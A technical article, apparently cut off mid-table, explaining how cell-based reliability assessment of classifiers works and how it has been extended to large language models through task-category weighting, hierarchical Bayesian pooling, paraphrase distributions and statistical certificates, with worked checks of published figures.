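# Can cell-based reliability assessment be extended from small classifiers to foundation models?

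## How cell-based reliability assessment works

Cell-based reliability assessment estimates how often a machine-learning classifier will make mistakes in actual use. An assessor divides the space of possible inputs into small regions, called cells, estimates the classifier's error rate in each, and averages those rates, weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur in use. The result is an estimate of the probability that the classifier will get the next input wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* for models that choose one label from a fixed list. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks, accept almost any text or image and answer in free form. Whether the method can be extended to them depends on the assumptions behind each of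 its steps.

### The operational profile and the failure probability

The method takes two ideas from software engineering. The first is the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs or tasks a system receives in use. Musa (1999) described it as a complete set of functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In his telephone example, answered voice calls for people without a pager had a probability of 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15.

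The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on the next input drawn from that profile. For a classifier it is

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

where Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at input x, and I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Nothing in this formula belongs to the software alone. The same program can have a low failure probability in one office and a high one in the next, because the two sets of people ask it for different things. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point about software in general, and adds that a test sample with a different profile from the real one can bias the estimate.

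The obvious way to estimate λ is to draw inputs from the profile, run the classifier and count the errors. If the trials are independent and all the inputs come from the same distribution, the share of errors estimates λ and a binomial confidence interval gives the uncertainty. This takes many runs when failures are rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which deals with ordinary programs, gives the example of a failure that affects one input in ten thousand. A tester may need many thousands of runs to see it once, and many more to estimate its rate precisely. The paper's remedy is to split the input space along the program's own branches and examine each region separately, which helps when failures cluster in a few regions.

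A neural network has no comparable set of branches to follow. By 2021, machine-learning researchers had many methods for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model changes its answer. Finding one proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and neither does a search that finds none. Zhao and colleagues wanted to derive a failure rate from this local evidence.

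### Four steps from local tests to one number

The assessor first divides the input space into non-overlapping cells that cover it completely. The cells must be small enough that all inputs in one cell share one correct label, because the method tests for astuteness, which is robustness to the correct label. A test of local robustness alone checks whether a model's output stays the same for inputs close to a given one. It needs no labels, but it can't show whether the output is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust but unreliable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier astute at a point if it returns the correct label for every input within a given distance. Zhao and colleagues relax this definition by measuring a cell's astuteness as the share of inputs in it that the classifier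 labels correctly. The cell's failure rate is one minus that share.

Measuring astuteness requires knowing the correct label everywhere in the cell, including at points nobody has looked at. For this, the method relies on r-separation, a property Yang and colleagues observed in image datasets, where inputs with different correct labels lie at least a distance 2r apart. They measured the distance between two images by the largest change in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.737 apart, while attacks on MNIST classifiers are usually limited to changes of 0.1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the closest pair was 0.212 apart and the usual attack limit was 0.031. If cells are smaller than this gap between labels, one labelled example determines the correct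 label for its whole cell. The tester can then generate any number of new inputs there without paying anyone to label them, which is most of the method's appeal.

The gap is measured on a finite dataset, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it proves nothing about the distribution behind the data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports the same measurement on thirteen other datasets, only eight of which were fully separated. In the other five, some examples had very similar features but different labels, mostly where the data had been reduced to yes-or-no features.

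The next step is to estimate each cell's usage weight, the share of actual use that falls in that cell. With tens of thousands of cells, a simple count would leave many weights at zero, so Zhao and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every recorded input and averages the bumps into one continuous density. A cell's weight is then roughly the density at its centre times its volume. To see how much the weights would change with a different sample, they refit the density on resampled copies of the data. This requires no labels, but the recorded inputs must represent real use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, the extended version of the method, that training sets often don't, because engineers tend to balance them across classes so that the model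 learns the rare ones too.

To estimate a cell's failure rate, the assessor draws random inputs from inside the cell, runs the classifier on them and counts the wrong answers. The draws are uniform, on the assumption that inputs so close together differ only by noise. How the assessor gets the correct label depends on what the cell contains:

- If it holds labelled data points that agree, their label is the cell's label.
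- If it holds data points with different labels, the estimate of r was too large. The assessor sets the failure rate of that cell to 1, which is deliberately pessimistic.
- If it holds no data points, the classifier itself votes. The assessor takes the label that the model predicts most often for random inputs in the cell and treats it as correct.

The last rule is by far the weakest part of the procedure. If the model predicts the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the vote is unanimous and the cell enters the sum with a failure rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues address this by assuming that the model does better than random guessing in any given cell. Dong and colleagues call this a strong assumption where the model fails systematically, and suggest paying people to label inputs in those regions.

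Finally the assessor adds up:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

The failure probability is the sum, over all m cells, of each cell's usage weight times its failure rate. For example, if three cells have usage weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and failure rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, their contributions are 0.0007, 0.002 and 0.02, and the failure probability is 0.0227. Almost nine tenths of it comes from the least-used cell. If another group of users has weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the same classifier, with the same cell failure rates, has a failure probability of 0.1421, more than six times as high.

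Both factors in each product are estimates, so the assessor also needs a margin of error. Zhao and colleagues compute a variance for every weight and every failure rate, then combine the variances by assuming that the weights and failure rates are all independent. Their upper bound is the estimated failure probability plus a multiple of the square root of the total variance. The multiple is 1.96 for a 97.5% bound.

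### The two-dimensional example

The worked example comes from a student competition that Siemens Mobility, a maker of rail technology, ran in 2021. An assessor marks part of a unit square as red, leaves the rest green, and draws points from a distribution that the contestants do not see. The contestants get a sample of coloured points and must bound the probability that their classifier mislabels the next one. Labelling a red point green represents the dangerous error, like mistaking a red traffic light for a green one. According to the competition text, a misclassification probability of one in a thousand or lower might be acceptable for safety-related uses, but safety-critical uses would need a much lower one.

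Zhao and colleagues estimated from the sample that r was 0.004013. They chose square cells with sides of 0.004, just under that, which gave a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells. The classifier got 1.80% of the test points wrong. The method estimated the failure probability at 0.004891, a little over a quarter of the test error but still about five times the Siemens target, though the estimate counts harmless errors as well as dangerous ones. According to the README of *ReAsDL*, the project's code repository, the classifiers in the two-dimensional experiments were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, not deep networks. This makes little difference to the arithmetic, because the method treats the model as a black box.

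Two more synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense, went through the same procedure. The last column below is recalculated from the published formula.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Estimated failure probability | Printed "variance" | Printed 97.5% bound | Bound if the figure really is a variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | about 0.0088 |
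| Sparse data | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | about 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | about 0.0080 |

The published bounds do not follow from the published variances. In the running example, the variance is listed as 0.000004. Its square root is 0.002, and adding 1.96 times that to 0.004891 gives about 0.0088. The published bound of 0.004899 is correct only if 0.000004 is already a standard deviation. The other two rows show the same pattern, allowing for rounding. Most likely the column has the wrong heading and the bounds are what the researchers meant to report, but a reader who relies on the heading will calculate a bound nearly twice as high. Dong and colleagues reprint the figures and the formula unchanged.

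Even on the more generous reading, a margin of 0.000008 looks far too narrow. Dong and colleagues calculate it by assuming that the errors in the 62,500 weights are independent and so largely cancel in the sum. But the errors can't be completely independent, because the weights must add up to one. Dong and colleagues also give the width parameter of the bumps as 0.2, which is fifty times the side of a cell. Each recorded point therefore affects the weights of thousands of neighbouring cells, and the errors in those weights rise and fall together. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to justify, but keep it because it makes the mathematics tractable.

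The gap between the estimate and the test error is harder to explain away. If the test points come from the operational profile, their error rate is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and at 0.0180 it is well above either version of the bound. Dong and colleagues take the low average failure rate of the cells as a sign that the model is robust, and regard their estimate as a middle point that takes account of use. But the estimate may be too low because of the voting rule for empty cells, which leaves errors out of the sum where the model is confidently wrong and there is no data point to reveal it. The three datasets fit this explanation, since the test error is nearly ten times the estimate with sparse data and only one and a half times with dense data. Three synthetic datasets that also differ in shape aren't enough to confirm it, but an assessor who saw such a gap in practice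 would do well to trust the test points first.

An unweighted average over the cells of the running example gives 0.002982. The weighted figure is higher because the border between red and green, where most mistakes happen, runs through the busiest part of the square.

r-separation may also not hold near that border, because nothing in the competition's rules keeps red and green points a fixed distance apart. If points can fall on both sides of the border, a large enough sample will contain a red and a green point closer together than any given cell width. The estimated r was indeed less than half as large for the dense dataset (0.002001) as for the sparse one (0.004392). r-separation may well hold better for real photographs of cats and dogs, since few things are halfway between the two.

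### What changes with a foundation model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't change by tiny amounts as pixel values can. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes one token, and even that may reverse the correct answer. "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 97 a prime number?" differ in one digit, but the correct answers are no and yes. If distance means the number of edits, two prompts with different correct answers can be as close as any two different prompts. In such places, a cell that satisfies r-separation contains exactly one prompt, so a labelled example can't be used to infer the correct answers for its neighbours.

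Randomness in the output is a smaller problem. A trained classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, but language models usually pick each token by a random draw, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The formula for λ still works if the tester replaces I(x), which is either 0 or 1, with the probability that a response to x is a failure. Estimating that probability requires running each prompt several times.

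Free-form answers are a bigger problem for the method. A request to summarise a contract has many acceptable answers, so the inputs in a cell have no single correct label to share. A person, a program or another model has to judge whether each output is a failure. The method therefore loses its easy supply of labelled test cases around every data point. It also can't use a simple vote in empty cells, because two good summaries rarely match word for word.

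A chat model's reply depends on everything earlier in the session, so the input is more than the latest message. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the weighted sum to language models. It notes that for systems with memory, an input may have to mean the whole sequence since the last restart, and it limits its own model to tasks that each start in a fresh session. Long histories multiply the number of possible inputs. They also make it harder to separate the system from its use, because people write their next message in reply to the model's last one, and a different model would have received different messages.

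### Five conditions

Zhao and colleagues state six assumptions. These assumptions, the definition of the failure probability, and the amount of computation required can be summarized as five conditions that any extension to foundation models has to meet, replace or do without.

1. The partition is manageable. The cells must cover all inputs without overlap, and there must be few enough of them to test each one, or at least to draw a fair sample. Two input dimensions with 250 divisions each give 62,500 cells, and ten dimensions would give about 10²⁴. Image classifiers, with hundreds or thousands of pixel values, had already forced the method into compromises.

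2. Each cell has one correct answer, and the assessor can find out what it is. Where the inputs in a cell call for different answers, checking all of them against one label produces a number that no longer measures failure.

3. The local check is affordable. In the running example it took 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for the whole square on one machine. The cost rises with the price of running the model, with the rarity of the failures, and with the price of judging an output when a comparison of labels won't do.

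4. The usage weights are known and stable. An error in the weights passes straight into the result. In the three-cell example, moving five percentage points of use from the safest cell to the worst one raises the failure probability from 0.0227 to about 0.033. The weights must also still hold when somebody relies on the number, which may be months after the assessor collected the data.

5. The trials are independent. This is a condition on the system in use, separate from the assumption that the errors in the estimates are independent. It is what allows an assessor to go from one input to many: with a failure probability of 0.0227, the chance of a hundred inputs in a row without a failure is 0.9773 to the hundredth power, or about 10%. If one mistake makes the next more likely, as it can when a model builds on its own earlier output, the calculation no longer holds, even if the average failure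 rate is correct.

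## Task categories in place of cells

The weighted sum in the cell method works for any regions that cover all use without overlap, whether they are four broad kinds of task or 62,500 tiny squares. The cells were small only so that one labelled example could supply the correct answer for its neighbours. A tester who can judge each answer another way, with an answer key or unit tests (short programs that check whether a piece of code works), can use much larger regions.

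Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models) in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* in 2026. Xingyu Zhao, the first author of the 2021 cell method, is a co-author. HIP-LLM replaces cells with task categories, such as coding, and subcategories, such as Python coding. The assessor counts how many test tasks the model gets right in each subcategory, and uses no evidence about robustness around any single input.

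The case for keeping the weighted sum is that it gives a failure probability for a particular user's tasks, with a margin of error. Current practice is mostly to quote benchmark scores, which usually come without a margin of error. A score of 90% describes the benchmark's questions and isn't a failure probability for someone whose tasks differ from them. The sum also keeps the test results separate from the assumptions about use, so when people start using a model differently, the assessor changes only the weights. The same counts can serve different readers. A vendor can weight all the categories, a programmer only the coding ones, and a Python developer can look at a single subcategory. Much of the evidence already exists, since benchmarks tend to be sorted by type of task.

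When regions are larger, the tests in each one have to resemble real use within it. This hardly mattered with cells, because inputs in the same cell were nearly alike, but Python tasks differ a great deal. Suppose a model gets 95% of short scripts right and 45% of larger programs, and the test set contains equal numbers of both. The measured success rate is 70%. If nine out of ten real requests are for short scripts, the success rate in use is 90%, and even an exact weight for "Python coding" won't correct the error. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat every task in a subcategory as equally likely, though an assessor who knows more can use another distribution.

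### From test counts to a range of estimates

HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure:

$$R(n,\pi)=\Pr(\text{tasks } 1,\dots,n \text{ all succeed})$$

Here π is the operational profile, and each task is an independent draw from it. A task can be one question or a series of prompts with a single goal. When n is 1, R equals one minus the failure probability.

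In each subcategory, the assessor runs N tasks and counts C successes. If each subcategory were assessed on its own, the standard choice would be the Beta-Binomial model. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution expressing what the assessor believes about the success rate before any tests. The prior is usually a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β act as counts of imaginary successes and failures. Updating the prior with the test results gives the posterior distribution, whose mean is (α + C)/(α + β + N).

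HIP-LLM gives all the subcategories in one category the same prior, and treats that prior as unknown too. It has a mean μ, which is the typical success rate in the category, and a strength ν, which is the number of imaginary tasks it counts for. For given values of μ and ν, the estimated success rate of a subcategory is

$$\frac{C+\mu\nu}{N+\nu}$$

Statisticians call this partial pooling. For example, let μ be 0.8 and ν be 50. A subcategory with 5 successes in 10 tests gets an estimate of 45/60, or 0.75, because the evidence from related tasks outweighs its own. One with 500 successes in 1,000 tests gets 540/1,050, or about 0.51, which is close to its own result. A subcategory with no tests gets μ. This is better than using the model's own vote, as was done for empty cells, because the estimate rests on tests of related tasks and comes with wide uncertainty. The assessor doesn't have to fix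 μ and ν in advance, because the test results from the whole category update both.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) had already applied partial pooling to AI evaluation in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body that tests advanced models. The framework deals with nested evaluations that are expensive to run, where many groups of tests are likely to be small. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) supports the approach. On question-answering benchmarks, hierarchical Bayesian models gave less biased estimates than methods that ignored the nesting. Those methods could show differences between models that weren't there. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates.

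Pooling can also hide a weakness. In the HIP-LLM experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another, and the two tests are subcategories of the same category. Suppose the second test had contained only 20 questions, with 11 answered correctly, and the shared prior had a mean of 0.9 and a strength of 25. The pooled estimate for the second test would be 33.5/45, or 0.74, which is far too high because the model is good at the other task. In principle, pooling can weaken when the results of two subcategories differ, but two subcategories provide very little evidence about how much subcategories vary.

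Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat top-level categories, such as coding and law, as independent. They reason that these categories rely on different skills and largely separate training data, so failures in one are little guide to failures in the other. They acknowledge that the real dependencies are more complicated. An assessor who doubts that two categories are independent can make them subcategories of a new, larger one. If a general weakness, such as misreading long instructions, affects both coding and law, the errors in the two estimates will tend to go in the same direction, and a calculation that assumes independence will give too narrow a range for the total.

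The "imprecise" in the name refers to the priors. The mean μ and the strength ν need their own distributions, which together have four more parameters, and an assessor can rarely justify exact values for these. In HIP-LLM the assessor gives a range for each parameter, repeats the calculation for many combinations, and reports the lowest and highest results as an envelope. The paper illustrates this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A prior with α and β both equal to 2 gives an estimated chance of heads of 5/14, or 0.36. If α and β can each lie anywhere from 1 to 3, the estimates run from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. The paper gives 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow for the priors it lists.

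In another of the paper's examples, an assessor believes that a model's success rate in reasoning is between 0.8 and 0.9. The recipe converts this belief into a range of 24 to 90 for one parameter and 3 to 20 for the other. But the method allows every combination of the two, including 24 with 20, which gives a prior mean of 0.55. The envelope therefore covers opinions that the assessor doesn't hold, which makes it more cautious but also makes its meaning harder to explain.

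The last step is the weighted sum, which now has two levels:

$$p_L=\sum_i W_i \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}$$

Here θ is the success rate of a subcategory, Ω is the subcategory's share of use within its category, W is the category's share of all use, and p_L is the success rate of the whole language model. The weights Ω and W can be fixed numbers or, if the assessor is unsure of them, probability distributions. The calculation takes little computing power, so the number of regions is no longer an obstacle. It ran on an ordinary processor in an online notebook and needed about 314 megabytes of memory with 40 subcategories in each category.

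### Four models and a change of use

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. The coding category consisted of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems in Python. The reasoning category consisted of BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. The researchers sent each task as a separate request with no history and gave the model one attempt, though they also tried counting the best of three.

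The weights are proportional to the sizes of the datasets because no data on real use were available. Coding therefore counts as 14.9% of all use and reading as 85.1%. The last two columns of the table below are weighted averages of the scores.

| Model | MBPP | DS-1000 | BoolQ | RACE-H | Average, equal weights | Average, dataset-size weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.440 | 0.490 | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
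| GPT-4o | 0.471 | 0.420 | 0.909 | 0.552 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.450 | 0.493 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.447 | 0.483 | 0.883 | 0.859 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Sonnet 4.5 rises from 0.67 to 0.81 only because the two reading datasets are larger than the two coding ones, and not because it answers more questions correctly. The paper calls dataset size a stand-in that isn't suitable for a real deployment, and it sketches how an assessor could get weights from usage logs.

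The scores are best read as illustrations of the arithmetic, not as a guide to how good these models are, let alone newer ones. The paper reports them inconsistently. It gives Sonnet 4.5 a score of 0.450 on MBPP in one place and 0.471 in another, under the same rule for success. On RACE-H, the table of scores has Haiku 3.5 as the best of the four models and GPT-4o as clearly the worst, but the description of the posterior curves has Haiku as the worst and GPT-4o as second best. The curves and the table probably come from different sets of results.

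The most useful experiment changes the mix of tasks and keeps the scores fixed. GPT-4o scored 0.909 on BoolQ and 0.552 on RACE-H. If RACE-H makes up a tenth of its reading tasks and BoolQ the rest, its average is 0.9 × 0.909 + 0.1 × 0.552, or about 0.87. If RACE-H makes up nine tenths, the average is about 0.59. The failure probability more than triples, from 0.13 to 0.41, though the model hasn't changed. The same shift lowers Sonnet 4.5's average only from about 0.89 to 0.85, because its two scores, 0.900 and 0.840, are closer together.

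The effect equals the change in weight times the gap between the scores, which is 0.8 × 0.357 for GPT-4o and 0.8 × 0.060 for Sonnet. An assessor can tell how much the weights matter before anyone has measured them, because the average always lies between the lowest and highest subcategory scores. If those scores are close together, rough estimates of the weights are enough.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that Sonnet 4.5 is robust at the category level. That is fair for these two reading tests, but the model's scores range from 0.45 to 0.90 across all four datasets, so a shift from reading to coding would greatly worsen its performance. The researchers also expected general-purpose models to be less sensitive to the mix of tasks than specialised ones. The experiment can't settle this because all four models are general-purpose, and GPT-4o was very sensitive to the mix.

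### The chance of a run without failures

An assessor can also use the success rate to predict runs of tasks. At a rate of 0.81, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.81 to the tenth power, or about 12%. At GPT-4o's rate of 0.68, it is about 2%. The paper's text is again inconsistent with its table of scores. In the text, the success rate for a single task is between 0.80 and 0.87 for all four models, with GPT-4o just behind Sonnet 4.5. When calculated from the table and the stated weights, GPT-4o's rate is the lowest by a wide margin.

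When the success rate is uncertain, raising its mean to a power underestimates the chance of a long run of successes. If a subcategory has 9 successes in 10 tests and a flat prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, the posterior mean is 0.83, and 0.83 to the tenth power is about 0.16. Averaging the tenth power over the whole posterior gives 0.26, because rates above 0.83 raise the chance of ten straight successes far more than rates below it reduce that chance. HIP-LLM does this averaging for every prior in the set, which is an improvement on raising a benchmark score to a power.

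Under the assumptions of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a model with a higher true success rate is more likely to achieve a run of successes of any length. But greater uncertainty raises the predicted chance of a long run, so a model can overtake a better one in the forecast because it has had fewer tests. They suggest that a legal team with many documents to check might prefer a model whose curve starts lower but falls more slowly. If that curve ends higher, however, the crossing is a sign of missing evidence and a reason to run more tests.

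The formula also assumes that the category of each new task has nothing to do with the category of the last one. People don't work like that. Suppose half of GPT-4o's users only bring it questions like those in BoolQ, and the other half only questions like those in RACE-H. The average success rate is 0.73, and the formula gives a 21% chance of five successes in a row. The first group actually has a 62% chance and the second a 5% chance, which averages to 34%. The single-task figure is correct for the population as a whole, but the five-task figure is wrong for everybody. This happens even if the model remembers nothing from one task to the next. (The researchers look at the effect of memory in a separate experiment.)

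### The comparison on synthetic data

To test whether HIP-LLM gives better estimates than simpler methods, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with a known overall success rate of 0.5860. The system had two categories, each with two subcategories. They generated random test results for one sample of 1,900 tasks and another of 19,000, then used four methods to estimate the overall success rate from each sample: a Beta-Binomial model with a flat prior, a Beta-Binomial model with priors centred on the true values, HiBayES, and HIP-LLM.

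Each method used three sets of weights. One followed the sizes of the datasets, one was the true set with random errors of up to 20%, and one was the true set itself. If the argument for operational profiles is right, the true weights should on average give the smallest errors. For the large sample, the paper reports these results:

| Weights | Error, flat Beta-Binomial | Error, HiBayES | Error, HIP-LLM | HIP-LLM medians | HIP-LLM 90% interval |
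|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset sizes | 0.0047 | 0.0049 | 0.0000–0.0006 | 0.5860–0.5866 | 0.5846–0.5968 |
| True weights with errors | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0096–0.0108 | 0.5752–0.5764 | 0.5794–0.5978 |
| True weights | 0.0068 | 0.0069 | 0.0063–0.0076 | 0.5784–0.5797 | 0.5832–0.6024 |

HIP-LLM has by far its smallest error when the weights come from dataset sizes, a choice the paper argues against. With the true weights, its error is at least ten times as large and about the same as the other methods'.

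The last two columns can't both be right in the second and third rows, where every median lies below the lower end of the 90% interval. Each prior in the set produces a posterior whose median is higher than its 5th percentile. The lower end of the interval is the smallest of these 5th percentiles, so no median can lie below it. The preprint by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues and the accepted manuscript of the journal article, dated March 2026, contain the same figures.

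HIP-LLM's printed medians are more likely to be wrong than its intervals. The midpoints of its three intervals are 0.5907, 0.5886 and 0.5928, almost the same as the flat Beta-Binomial model's medians of 0.5907, 0.5887 and 0.5928. If HIP-LLM's real medians are near those midpoints, its errors are about 0.005, 0.003 and 0.007, the same as for the other methods, and the near-perfect result in the first row is a mistake. This would also fit the researchers' remark that all methods give nearly identical medians in the large sample, which isn't true of the medians they print.

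Even with correct medians, this test couldn't rank the methods. The tables appear to use one set of random results for each sample size, and with a single set the true weights can give the largest error by chance. Chance probably also explains why the other three methods have their largest errors in the last row. The intervals there are about 0.019 wide, while the three methods' errors differ by no more than 0.0003. A proper comparison would repeat the simulation hundreds of times and count how often each method's interval contains the true value. It would also need subcategories that differ more. Replacing the dataset-size weights with the true ones moves the flat Beta-Binomial estimate by only 0.002, whereas the change of mix moved GPT-4o's average by 0.29.

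Priors should matter in the small sample, and its figures are at least consistent with one another. With the true weights, the flat Beta-Binomial model has an error of 0.0078 and HiBayES one of 0.0110. HIP-LLM's error ranges from 0.0044 to 0.0122, depending on the prior. That is lower than every other method's error with the best prior and higher than all of them with the worst, and an assessor who doesn't know the true answer can't tell the best prior from the worst. The Beta-Binomial model with well-chosen priors has an error of 0.0064, but those priors were centred on the right answers, and the researchers say this advantage would disappear with a bad prior.

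These experiments give no reason to think that HIP-LLM is more accurate than a Beta-Binomial model simple enough for a spreadsheet. Its advantage is that it shows how much the prior affects the result. In the small sample its 90% interval runs from 0.5446 to 0.6100, about a fifth wider than that of HiBayES, and the extra width is uncertainty that a model with a single prior leaves out. For cautious decisions, the lower end of the 90% interval is a better worst-case estimate than the lowest of the medians, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend. Under the prior that produces that median, the true success rate has an even chance of being lower.

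### Inputs near a tested one

An assessor who uses task categories instead of cells can compute a failure probability and a stated range for a general-purpose model from the kind of tests people already run. But this method gives up the local evidence that cells provide, so it can't support claims about inputs close to a tested one.

Part of that loss is in the number of test results. Without the cell method's easy supply of labelled inputs, each task counts once and needs its own judgement of success or failure. If a model passes N independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/N. To support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand, it would have to pass about 3,000 tasks without an error, and those tasks would have to match real use. Models with success rates like those in the table are far from meeting this requirement, but it matters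 for narrow tasks that models do almost perfectly.

The other part concerns wording. Zhao, writing alone in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues for bringing local robustness back. Zhao starts with a pocket calculator that ignores spaces. It gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25", so one test covers both. But a language model may answer two wordings of the same request differently. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model from Meta, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A test with one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will handle other wordings.

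A category estimate can still be accurate if the test prompts are a random sample of what people type, because the sample then contains the different wordings in the right proportions and the average accounts for them. Zhao accepts this, and warns against counting the same variation twice. But benchmark questions usually come in one standard format, so a success rate of 0.9 on BoolQ applies to questions in that format. Even a perfect random sample gives only an average. A user whose prompt has just worked would need a test of local robustness to find out whether a slightly different version would work too.

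Zhao proposes adding a layer between the category and the prompt. For each task, the assessor would describe the ways a given group of users might word it, with their frequencies, and estimate how often the model succeeds across all of them. The hard part is establishing which changes of wording leave the task the same and how often people make them. Zhao suggests looking at the edits users make to their own prompts and, where the frequencies remain uncertain, taking the lowest success rate over a set of plausible distributions.

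## Guarantees over sets of prompts in place of local robustness

Zhao's extra layer between the category and the prompt would show how well a model handles text inputs that are close together, as cells did for images. But "close" needs a new meaning for text, because changing a single digit can reverse the correct answer to a question. Several research groups have replaced distance with a prompt distribution, a specified way of drawing random prompts, such as paraphrases of one request.

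The cell method suits this change because a cell's failure rate is already an average over random points in a small region. The failure rate over random paraphrases of "Summarise this contract on one page" is the same kind of average, provided that the paraphrases call for the same answer or that a judge can assess each reply. A program can generate as many paraphrases as the tester's budget allows. If it draws each one independently, standard statistical methods apply, and the tester doesn't need access to the model's internals. The distribution can also include changes people really make, such as typos or reordered sentences, even when the resulting prompts are many edits apart.

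### The cost of a worst-case guarantee

The alternative is to keep the distance and seek a guarantee for every input within it. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used randomized smoothing to do this for safety detectors, which are models that flag harmful requests. The detector classifies many copies of a prompt with random tokens masked or replaced, and the prompt counts as harmful if the average output exceeds a threshold.

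The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each token is masked with probability β, and someone changes d tokens of the prompt. With probability β^d the mask hides all the changed tokens, and the detector then sees the same text as before. If the detector flags a share p of the masked copies of the original prompt, it must flag at least

$$p-(1-\beta^{d})$$

of the copies of the changed one. With β at 0.1 and two changed tokens, p has to be above 0.99 for this to guarantee anything. With four changed tokens it has to be above 0.9999.

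To establish a share that close to 1, Chen and colleagues drew a million samples for each of 50 harmful requests, or 50 million for every combination of detector and type of noise. At a hundred samples a second, that would take nearly six days. For whole-token changes, a detector based on GPT-4o had the best guarantee, which covered 2.02 changed tokens on average. It relied on a threshold so low that a prompt is flagged if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.1 for six configurations, the average fell to zero.

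More computing power wouldn't help much. The researchers judged by hand how many tokens of each request someone could change before it might stop being harmful, which averaged 2.12. A larger radius would include requests with a different meaning, for which "harmful" might be the wrong label. The guarantee covers only replaced tokens, not added or deleted ones, and it applies to the detector's classification, not the quality of a model's answer.

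### Confidence intervals over random prompts

A tester who only wants the average over a prompt distribution can manage with a few hundred samples. The tester draws n prompts, runs the model once on each, counts x successes and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a success rate that is valid at any sample size. Its lower limit p_L and upper limit p_U solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

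where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Suppose a model handles 18 of 20 random paraphrases correctly. If its true success rate were 0.683, it would do that well or better only 2.5% of the time, so 0.683 is the lower limit. If the true rate were 0.988, it would do that badly or worse only 2.5% of the time, which makes 0.988 the upper limit. With 180 successes out of 200, the interval narrows to between 0.85 and 0.94. The tester has to choose n in advance, since someone who keeps sampling until the interval looks good no longer has 95% confidence.

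This makes the result a statistical certificate, a bound that holds with a stated confidence. The QuaCer certifiers of 2024 and 2025 each applied the idea to one property. One put random combinations of provocative instructions in front of pairs of prompts that differed in the gender of the person mentioned, and tested whether the model's replies changed. Another drew questions at random from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Researchers from the same group generalised the approach in a programming language, *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The tester writes a short program that picks connected items from a graph and turns them into a prompt, and *Lumos* runs it n times from the same starting state. The judge and other tools mustn't store anything between runs, or the runs would no longer be independent.

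The language also handles images. Chaudhary and colleagues used a driving simulator to produce random street scenes and asked two small vision-language models about them, with 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. These are 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
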